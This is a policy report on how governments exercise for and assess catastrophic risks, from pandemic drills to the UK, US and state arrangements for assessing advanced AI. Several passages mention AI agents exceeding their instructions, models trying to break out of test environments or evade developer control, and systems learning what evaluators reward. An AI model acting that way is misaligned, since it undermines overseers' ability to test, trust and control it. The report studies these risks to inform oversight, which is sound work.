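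Exercise Pegasus was the first big test of these promises. A health minister called it the largest non-military exercise ever held in the UK, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. Every government department took part, as did the devolved governments and representatives of local forums. The main exercise days were 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, and covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new disease (Parallel Parliament, 2025). According to the UK Government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), the organisers deliberately chose a scenario unlike previous pandemics.

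Starting the exercise when the disease emerged corrected the main fault in Cygnus, because officials had to decide what to do while they might still contain it. The scenario still used only one disease, so it could not test how well the plans would work for one that spreads differently. The government intends to adapt its respiratory disease plan to four other routes of transmission, including insects and contaminated food.

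The full findings are due in winter 2026, but early ones appeared in March 2026 in the implementation paper for the pandemic strategy. Participants needed clearer rules about who makes which decisions, and local organisations in particular needed better guidance. Departments also needed to agree how to divide protective equipment among groups of frontline workers. The health department's earlier work on emergency legal powers proved valuable.

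The Crimson Contagion exercise also revealed unclear responsibilities. This finding probably recurs partly because governments are bad at fixing the problem, and partly because it is the easiest one to notice when officials from many departments work together. A large emergency involves so many organisations that no plan can settle every responsibility in advance, but officials can at least agree who decides when two departments disagree.

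The strategy that followed assigns most actions to a named department. It includes about £1 billion for health protection over the current spending period, though that sum covers more than the lessons of Pegasus. The health department must finish a draft law for pandemics of every kind by March 2027, and must review and test its plans for distributing protective equipment at least once a year. These are improvements on the response to Cygnus. But most of the actions are due only "between now and 2030", which makes it hard for Parliament to tell whether a department is late. Hallett had criticised an earlier government strategy for having no deadlines.

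Live play ended on 5 November 2025, according to a written answer from the health minister Dalton (2025), in *Disease Control*. A report in winter 2026 would come at least a year after most participants had finished. The government could have published separate reports on the first three phases, though it can argue that the exercise was not over because it planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026.

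### Asteroids and solar storms

Pandemics are a hard test because the response depends on millions of people and large amounts of equipment. The first stage of an asteroid response is much simpler because it needs only a few specialists to watch the sky and warn governments.

American agencies have rehearsed an asteroid impact several times. In the February 2022 exercise, participants had about six months' warning of an object roughly 70 metres across, too little time for a mission to deflect it. In the April 2024 exercise, they had fourteen years' warning of an asteroid with a 72% chance of hitting the Earth in 2038. Astronomers could not observe it again for seven months because it would pass behind the Sun, so participants had to decide whether to start paying for a space mission or wait for better data. According to NASA's summary, governments had no clear process for making such a decision,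 little ability to launch a mission quickly, and no developed plans for the disaster itself.

Eight months later, on 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered a real asteroid, 2024 YR4, between about 40 and 90 metres across. Astronomers calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. When the estimated chance of impact passed 1% in late January, the international warning network sent out a notice, as its rules required. The space agencies' planning group discussed the asteroid and decided to wait for more observations. The estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and fell to a few thousandths of one per cent within a week.

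An asteroid's estimated chance of hitting the Earth normally rises and then falls like this as observations improve. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 100 Earth-widths long, with every point equally likely, and the Earth lies on that line. The chance of a collision is then about 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. When more observations shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing. Officials who do not expect this may think the danger is growing, or that the astronomers made a mistake.

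Governments and space agencies handled 2024 YR4 well. They had agreed in advance what would trigger a warning, and the warning cost little to send. How much the exercises helped is less clear, because the 1% rule was older than the 2024 exercise. The asteroid also didn't test the weaknesses that participants had found, since it stopped being a threat before anyone had to pay for a spacecraft or plan an evacuation.

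The space-weather exercise of 8–9 May 2024 ended the day before a real solar storm. Participants worked through an imagined series of solar eruptions in early 2028, with astronauts on a mission to the Moon. On 10 May the real storm reached the top level of the American five-point scale, the first to do so since 2003. Forecasters had warned of it the day before, and grid operators took precautions. There was no large blackout, but errors in satellite navigation stopped some American farmers from planting.

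The real storm came too early to show whether the exercise had changed anything, because the after-action report did not appear until 2025. It was also too weak to test the worst fears, peaking at about 400 nT on the Dst index, well below the storms of 1989 and 1859. It was useful as a check on the exercise itself. Participants had called for better forecasts and more sensors, and the farmers' trouble with satellite navigation confirmed that its users need warnings about their own equipment as well as the grid.

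### What separated the exercises that led to change

The clearest British example of change came from a smaller exercise. In March 2015 officials tested whether four English hospital centres could cope with Ebola. The centres were confident of treating one patient but not several at once. Soon afterwards the health service set up a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, with four new treatment centres for airborne ones. Each normally had two beds, so the programme was not meant for a pandemic, but it dealt with the problem at the scale officials had tested.

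| Exercise or scenario | Who was responsible for acting | Money | Published | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2012 | Divided between federal and state governments | None attached | At once | A revised influenza plan, but no equipment reserve |
| Ebola surge, 2015 | Health service programme | Paid for new treatment centres | No public report at the time | Eight specialist beds |
| Alice, 2016 | Nobody | None attached | Not before the pandemic | Some actions partly done |
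| Cygnus, 2016 | Joint board | Too few staff | October 2020 | Eight of 22 lessons fully addressed |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | HHS, without power over other departments | None attached | September 2020 | Little time before the pandemic |
| Pegasus, 2025 | Named departments for most actions | Share of about £1 billion | Full report due winter 2026 | New strategy, not yet tested |

Making someone responsible for follow-up actions seems to be necessary but not sufficient. The best evidence is the difference between Alice and Cygnus, which involved the same health department within a year. A board with an incomplete plan and too few staff finished some of its work, while actions assigned to nobody mostly stalled. Money mattered most where a government had to buy or build something, such as beds, masks or laboratories, since drafting a law required far less of it.

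Publication also lets councils and hospitals use the findings, and lets outsiders ask what has happened to them. Germany's experience suggests that publishing them works only if somebody does ask. In January 2026 Lord Harris, who chairs the National Preparedness Commission, pressed the British government on Pegasus in a parliamentary question, and the minister who replied repeated the promise of a report that winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). An auditor can go further and check whether a department has done what it reports, as GAO did with the American work on EMP.

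None of this is proof, because there are only a few cases, they involve different diseases and governments, and nobody can rerun 2020 without Cygnus to see whether Britain would have done worse. Comparing death tolls doesn't provide proof either. Germany had done little about its own scenario, yet it had far fewer COVID-19 deaths per person than Britain in the first half of 2020, probably because it had more intensive care beds and could expand testing faster.

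The record also overrepresents failures, because governments hold inquiries into disasters, not into outbreaks that a well-trained hospital stopped at three patients. Exercises may also help in ways that leave no documents, such as when officials who met at a tabletop exercise know whom to call in a crisis. These benefits could be large, but a department can claim them for any exercise, so they are a poor reason to accept a list of unfinished actions. The national exercise that the American EMP law required in December 2020 has no public report from which to judge whether it helped.

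Britain's large home defence exercise in 2027 will be a harder test of the new promises, because much of what officials learn about the country's weaknesses in an attack would also be useful to an enemy. The government will therefore have a good reason to keep some findings secret. It could still publish the number of recommendations and the department and deadline for each, and give the rest to a parliamentary committee cleared to read it.

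## How do governments assess advanced AI now, and what has been proposed?

The British and American governments assess advanced AI mainly by testing new models and ordering one-off reviews after an incident. No law in force in either country requires the national government to assess catastrophic risks from AI more often than every ten years, the interval of the American report on global catastrophic risk. British officials treat AI in their national risk register as a long-term trend that worsens other dangers, but in October 2026 ministers promised to prepare for serious incidents with AI systems that act on their own. The American executive order of 29 September 2026 only changes what federal agencies call the technology, and companies report to their own boards under the voluntary accord signed the same day. The firmest recurring duties are in state law, especially in California, and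 apply mainly to developers.

### AI in the British risk register

The British government classes AI as a chronic risk, so AI does not appear on the register's chart of likelihood and impact. It affects the chart only through the acute risks it could make worse. The government gives cyberattacks as an example, since AI can automate them, making them faster and allowing less skilled people to carry them out. The department responsible for the risk of a cyberattack on water infrastructure should therefore consider AI whenever it updates its assessment.

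This approach makes even departments that know little about AI think about it. But it is poorly suited to loss of control, which can be acute rather than gradual, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. None of the seven risks that officials added to the register that month involves an AI system acting on its own. The nearest, "digital resilience failure", is about ordinary IT outages.

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), then security minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which covered dangers to national security, defence, the economy and society, including loss of control. He did not say whether the next register would include it.

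So the government has at least listed the risk, but Jarvis gave no scenario, likelihood or date for the next revision. People outside government can't look up and dispute an official likelihood band for loss of control, as they can for a severe solar storm. The government could publish a likelihood band without helping attackers, though some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of how an AI system might disable a hospital network would help them.

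### What the AI Security Institute does

Most of the British government's own evidence on AI comes from the AI Security Institute, a research body it created in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament by the AI minister (Narayan, 2026), says the institute has more than 100 technical specialists who test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report draws on two years of these tests in cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and other fields. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the Trends Report as a public assessment of how the strongest systems are changing.

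The institute measures, among other things, the length of the cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete by itself. This length had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in less than five, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still (ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Doubling every five months increases the length more than fivefold in a year, compared with 2.8 times when it doubles every eight months.

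Results like these show what a model can do in a test, which is only part of what a risk assessment needs. To estimate the chance of a disaster, officials would also need to know who can use the model, what its safeguards stop, how well the likely targets defend themselves and, for loss of control, how often a model attempts something nobody asked for. But tests give officials something to measure, which they lack for nuclear war.

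The institute depends on developers for access to their models. In October 2026 it could again test major American models before their release, after work with the developers and the US government. No British law guarantees this access, so a company or the US government could end it. Stuart Harvey, who runs a British data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. That would make the institute's access more secure, although a developer could respond by withholding its newest models from British customers.

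The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). Yet the United States has more companies to test, because most of the leading developers are there.

### Preparing for incidents with autonomous systems

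On 12 October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government would set up a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. He wanted to prepare for these systems behaving unexpectedly or going beyond their instructions. He wrote that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks.

The government wants a separate capability because officials think a serious incident with AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies that existing arrangements were built for, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the government on cyberattacks, are helping to work out how to respond. Officials will also look at how to identify and report serious incidents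 and near misses.

Reports of near misses could be especially valuable, because a hazard that causes few accidents may still produce many small failures that someone catches in time. Aviation regulators have learned a great deal from such reports.

The announcement also covered more familiar dangers. The government will extend two pilot projects that used AI to find and fix more than a thousand weaknesses in its computer systems (WAM (2026)). Ministers will also consider changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to protect essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight.

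Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She also warned that a reporting duty might fall only on the victims of an incident. Suppose an agent run by a foreign developer breaks into a hospital's records. If only the hospital had to report, it could say what it lost, but an assessor most needs to know what the agent was trying to do, and only the developer has the logs that show this.

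Her criticism is right about duties and dates. It is slightly unfair about the response capability, which the government said it would establish, not merely consider. But even for that capability, ministers set no date for a plan and did not promise an exercise.

### The attack of November 2026

Within weeks, a real cyberattack led the Department for Work and Pensions to take some of its online services offline on 27 November. Three days later Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a committee of MPs that the speed and nature of the activity suggested the attackers had used AI tools. He said officials had prepared for the scenario and followed "a well-rehearsed plan" (Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026)). Benefits and pensions continued as normal.

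This is the best public evidence that British officials have rehearsed for something like an AI incident, but it is weak. Burnham did not describe the rehearsals, and the government had not said who carried out the attack or which tools they used. The plan may have been a general one for cyberattacks, which could well have been enough. The NCSC said the weaknesses involved in recent AI-assisted attacks were not new and that ordinary attackers could already do the same things. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

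After the attack, Burnham ordered three inquiries: an urgent investigation, an expert-led review commissioned by the department, and a rapid assessment of cyber defences across government. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) also reports an NCSC forecast, published on 3 November, that AI-powered malware was "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. British intelligence analysts normally use that phrase for a probability of about 80–90%, well inside the register's top likelihood band. The forecast is one of the few official British statements about AI risk that readers can convert to a probability and check later.

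The AI Security Institute gave the prime minister a broader assessment in a letter of 29 November, which his office published the next day. Its staff believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. They were concerned partly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, and thought it had come much closer in recent months.

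The letter is unusually frank for an official document. It reached both the prime minister and the public within two days, so no department had to wait for the next edition of the register. But the institute has no obligation to write another letter, and a future prime minister would have no obligation to publish it.

Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). This directly involves the person with the most power to act on the subject, but the committee will last only as long as a prime minister wants it.

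Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. He proposed four principles: people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and bad actors are kept from getting the technology. The second and third principles would supply much of the information that a government assessment needs, if countries made them mandatory. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait a year for the summit. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

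### What the American government does

The intelligence agencies' annual assessment of worldwide threats is the most regular federal report that covers AI. In the 2025 edition, the agencies judged that China had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. The assessment is mainly about what foreign actors may do, so it is unlikely to include a judgement on whether an American company could lose control of its own AI system.

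The United States briefly required annual assessments of domestic AI risks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess each year how AI could make failures or attacks more likely in their sectors, and to send the results to the Department of Homeland Security. The agencies completed the first assessments within months. The Government Accountability Office reviewed them in December 2024 and found that none had fully evaluated the level of risk by combining the size of the harm with its likelihood. President Trump ended the annual requirement when he revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

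That episode is strong evidence for requiring periodic assessments by law. It also shows how officials assess a new technology in a hurry. They listed ways things might go wrong but mostly left out how likely these were.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that encourages developers to give the government and some infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release (Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026)). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. Officials can use the time to test a model and fix the weaknesses it might exploit, but developers may refuse, and the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, accused the administration of redoing something it had "hastily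 dismantled" (Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*).

The order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reproduces the text. The order gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of the new term. The only assessment it calls for is of whether the old definition needs changing. It requires no study of risk, no report to Congress and no exercise.

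### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the same day, the President and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking into other systems;
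- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor who also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

If a company's monitoring shows that a new model has tried to break out of its test environment, the accord says the team should deal with the fault, the auditor should check that the controls now work, and both should report to the board committee. The accord does not require anyone to tell the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits after very different tests, and an official who compared the results would learn little about which model was more dangerous.

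The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, which could close that gap. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may cause antitrust problems, since private plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow development. The accord's only statement on legislation is that it may make sense "over time".

On 4 October 2026 the President asked for one broad study of the risks and opportunities of AI. He announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who must report within 120 days, by 1 February 2027. Its leaders are the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. They will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

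DHS and FEMA are not among the four leaders of the group preparing the new report, although their staff are the people most likely to ask what happens after a disaster and who would supply water and power. The two agencies commissioned the country's only assessment of global catastrophic risk, in which RAND declined to give a figure for the risk from AI. The group may still use that assessment. The President has not announced any plan to repeat the new report.

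The Justice Department will deal with the group through a task force announced on 5 November. The task force coordinates investigations and court cases and recommends enforcement priorities (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). Prosecutors may learn a lot about misuse this way, but only after it has happened, and they must keep much of what they learn confidential until trial.

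The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 separately required the Defense Department to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including systems that match people at most mental tasks, and to report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The committee is temporary, so this too is a one-time assessment.

### An international report and a small exercise

The closest thing to a regular public assessment of AI risk is the International AI Safety Report, which countries at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report, and about 100 experts contribute. Its advisory panel has members nominated by about thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

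The International AI Safety Report reviews published research on what AI systems can do, how they could cause harm and which safeguards work. By design, it does not recommend policies. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two shorter updates came out in between, on the grounds that the field was changing too fast for a yearly report.

No treaty or statute requires the International AI Safety Report. Governments do not have to reply to it, and developers do not have to give its writers unpublished information. It has still come out more regularly than the EMP briefings that Congress required by law, probably because it has a permanent staff, hosted by Britain's AI Security Institute, and a chairman whose reputation depends on the result. Those are good reasons to expect another edition, as long as the British government keeps funding the work.

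Governments run exercises on AI less often than they publish reports on it. In June 2024, CISA ran what it called the first federal tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, with more than 50 experts from government and industry. It ran a second that September. Its January 2025 playbook, based partly on the two exercises, explains how companies and agencies can share information about attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them.

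The playbook gives the public more information than it got from the EMP exercise of December 2020. However, it is a guide for future incidents and doesn't describe what went wrong in the exercises, so readers cannot tell which weaknesses the participants found or whether anyone has fixed them. The exercises were about cybersecurity, and a scenario in which a developer cannot stop its own system would raise different questions, such as who may order a data centre to shut down and how quickly the operator could do it.

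### State laws

California has gone furthest in requiring developers to report on a schedule. Its advanced AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest projects reach.

Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and review it at least once a year. Before it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from models it uses internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries cover risks that testing before release can catch too late, because a company may use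 a powerful model for months before it sells access to anyone.

The law also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Because the office is an emergency agency, the people who would have to respond are the first to see any pattern in the reports. From 2027, the office must write a yearly summary of the incidents for the governor and the legislature, without naming the companies.

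Unlike the federal law on global catastrophic risk, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with a numerical threshold: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The causes it lists include a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The threshold is sensibly set far below a threat to civilisation, because a state that waited for a global catastrophe before requiring reports would receive none.

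The main weakness is that the company assesses itself. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries but has no duty to run its own tests, and an optimistic company's summary could look much like a careless one's.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives the state a more active role. Developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will assess the large developers and publish a report every year. The office is the clearest American example of a government body with a recurring duty to examine AI companies, though it will assess the companies' conduct and not the total risk to the public.

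Illinois's SB 315 adds safety audits, and in October 2026 California enacted laws for validating auditors. An auditor checks whether a company's controls exist and work as the company claims, while a risk assessor estimates how much danger remains if they do. A company could therefore pass every audit and still be building a system that no known control can contain.

### Bills in Congress

Of the main federal proposals, only the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act closely resembles the older assessment laws. It would require DHS to report to Congress every year on how terrorist groups use generative AI. The task is narrow enough for DHS to do well, since it already studies terrorism, and reporting yearly would let it notice when a group moved from making propaganda to more dangerous uses. The bill would not cover accidents or loss of control.

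Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require the Department of Energy to run a programme that tests the most advanced AI systems for signs of loss of control, misuse by adversaries and danger to critical infrastructure. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, including a model's code and the numerical weights that determine its behaviour. A company that released a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to propose permanent federal oversight to Congress and update the proposal each year.

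This bill would solve the problem of access, which every other arrangement described here leaves partly to the companies. But the department would need many more specialists than the government now employs on AI testing, and a central store of model weights would be an attractive target for foreign spies. More funding would solve the staffing problem. Testing models on the developers' own computers could reduce the security risk, but it would make the tests somewhat less independent.

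The FRONTIER Act, also before Congress, is closer to the approach of the states and the accord. According to Crowell & Moring, it includes internal risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide emergency powers but not regular assessment. The power to shut down a system could matter a great deal in a crisis, but officials would first have to recognise the crisis, and they are more likely to do so if someone has been assessing the systems all along.

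The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its supporters must introduce it again.

| Arrangement | Who assesses | How often | Access to developers' information | Who is told | Exercise required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK risk register | Departments, with expert reviewers | Rolling | No special right | Ministers; public version | None specific to AI |
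| UK AI Security Institute | Its own scientists | As new models appear | By agreement | Ministers; some results public | No |
| US global catastrophic risk report | DHS and FEMA | 10 years | No power to compel | Four committees of Congress | One, for the catastrophic incident annex |
| US order of June 2026 | Federal agencies | Before releases, if developers agree | Voluntary, 30 days ahead | Agencies and some infrastructure operators | No |
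| White House accord | Companies and outside auditors | No interval set | Auditors work with the company | Company board committee | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Group of federal officials | Once, within 120 days | By consultation | No recipient named | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts | About yearly, plus updates | Mostly published work | Governments and the public | No |
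| California SB 53 | Developers | Yearly review; internal-use summaries usually every 3 months | Compulsory reports and summaries | State emergency office and the public | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers and a state office | Yearly state report | Compulsory protocols and incident reports | State office and the public | No |
| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act (bill) | DHS | Yearly | No power over developers | Congress | No |
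| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Department of Energy | Testing of advanced systems; yearly update of oversight proposal | Compulsory on request | Congress | No |

The state laws could also be overturned. The Justice Department's new task force takes over the work of one announced in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. If a court struck down SB 53 or the RAISE Act before Congress passed a replacement, the companies' recurring reports would become voluntary again.

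## Does a periodic cycle suit the risks of advanced AI?

A periodic cycle only partly suits the risks of advanced AI. Plans tested in exercises and a standing duty to report would be as useful for AI as they are for pandemics. But intervals of four or ten years are far too long for a technology whose abilities, by some measures, double in months. Governments could report more often, but private companies would still hold most of the evidence. It is also doubtful that AI is a low-probability hazard. Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to more than 20%, partly because people define "catastrophe" differently.

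### AI compared with solar storms, EMP and pandemics

| Feature | Solar storm | EMP attack | Pandemic | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of change | Average chance steady for decades | Years, with arsenals and world politics | Decades for natural outbreaks, less for engineered ones | Months |
| Record to count | Many small storms, one as large as in 1859 | No attack | Many outbreaks over centuries | A few incidents, no catastrophe |
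| Actors who adapt | None | The attacker | None, unless somebody releases the disease on purpose | Developers, attackers and possibly the AI systems |
| Who holds the information | Public observatories and grid operators | Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories | Hospitals and laboratories in many countries | Mostly private developers |
| Warning signs | About 12 hours | Perhaps political tension, then almost nothing | Early cases, if doctors recognise them | Test results and near misses, if anyone reports them |
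| Can government make it less likely? | No | Yes, through deterrence and diplomacy | Partly | Yes, because people decide what to build |

A slow cycle works best for solar storms. The Sun's average activity will be much the same in ten years, so most of an old assessment will still hold, and officials mainly need to check what has changed in the power grid. An AI assessment on the same schedule would come to describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

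Like the risk from AI, the risk from EMP has almost no historical record and depends on human decisions. But government agencies and laboratories hold most of the secret information about EMP, so the Secretary of Homeland Security can ask colleagues for it. For AI, the Secretary would have to ask companies, and the law on global catastrophic risk provides no power to make them answer.

Pandemics are the hazard most like advanced AI. With both, a single accident could cause harm in many countries, smaller incidents may come first, and quick action may stop those incidents from growing. Britain neglected prevention before COVID-19. Doing the same with AI would be a worse mistake, because a developer can change a system before releasing it or decide not to build it.

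AI differs from all three because it may respond to the assessment itself. A company that knows which tests officials use can train its models to do well on them. An AI agent may also try to find out how the testers are scoring it. A good result can therefore mean either that the system is safe or that it has learned what the test rewards.

### How quickly an assessment ages

The most widely cited measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" calculated by METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives the same tasks to an AI model. It then estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Models usually finish much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for two hours.

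When METR (2026) updated its estimates in January, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Counting only models released since 2023, it had doubled every 131 days, or a little over four months, and since 2024 every 89 days. If the doubling time stays constant, the growth between two assessments is:

growth = 2^(gap between assessments ÷ doubling time)

| Gap | Example | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
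|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | California's summaries of internal use | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1 year | Germany's report to parliament | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 18 months | Last two British registers | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| 4 years | US briefing on EMP | 4,096-fold | 116-fold |
| 10 years | US report on global catastrophic risk | About a billion-fold | About 145,000-fold |

These figures illustrate how assessments become outdated, and the last row shows why they should not be read as predictions. Multiplying a one-hour task by a billion gives one that would take a person about half a million working years, and the measure would have become meaningless long before that point.

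Officials could also start from the error they are willing to accept. If they never want an assessment to be more than fourfold out of date, they can wait at most two doubling times between reports, which is 14 months on the long-run trend and eight months on the faster recent one. A yearly report would be frequent enough on the long-run trend but not on the recent one, and the American intervals are too long on both.

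Risk may not rise in proportion to capability, however. Suppose a model's horizon grows from two hours to sixteen. The chance that somebody uses it to cut off a city's water might not change if the water company has repaired its systems in the meantime, or it might go from almost nothing to something serious if the attack needed ten hours' work. An assessor can't tell which has happened from the longer horizon alone, but the increase is a good reason to reassess the risk.

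The measurements have serious limits too. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It estimated the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the January table, at 320 minutes, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 170 to 729. By May the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the strongest models, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

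The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might affect the doubling time, which would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

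A more fundamental objection is that tidy test problems are a poor guide to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compares the benchmark trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and argues that the trend greatly overstates how long a research task AI can complete. Naam also finds that the gap is widening. A constant overstatement would not affect the table, which shows only growth, but a widening one means that real abilities may be growing more slowly than the table assumes.

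OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. An accurate assessment of these agents in March would have been badly out of date by October.

Forecasts can also become outdated within weeks. On 14 January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative", because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. A government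 department that had begun clearing her January forecast with other departments might not have finished before she revised her view.

### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), a large study, challenges the idea that an AI catastrophe is improbable. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds, using the Delphi method. They rated only the subjects they said they knew, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk.

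For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable but less tangible harm, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, then assuming that they took cost-effective precautions. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest severity scores.

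| Risk | Carrying on as before (95% interval) | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Above 5% |

The experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes if nobody took further precautions. Even with the precautions, they put the chance above 5% for all 24. On the British register, which also assesses hazards over five years, a 5–25% chance scores 4 out of 5 for likelihood. Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group behind the study, said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks of 10% as intolerable.

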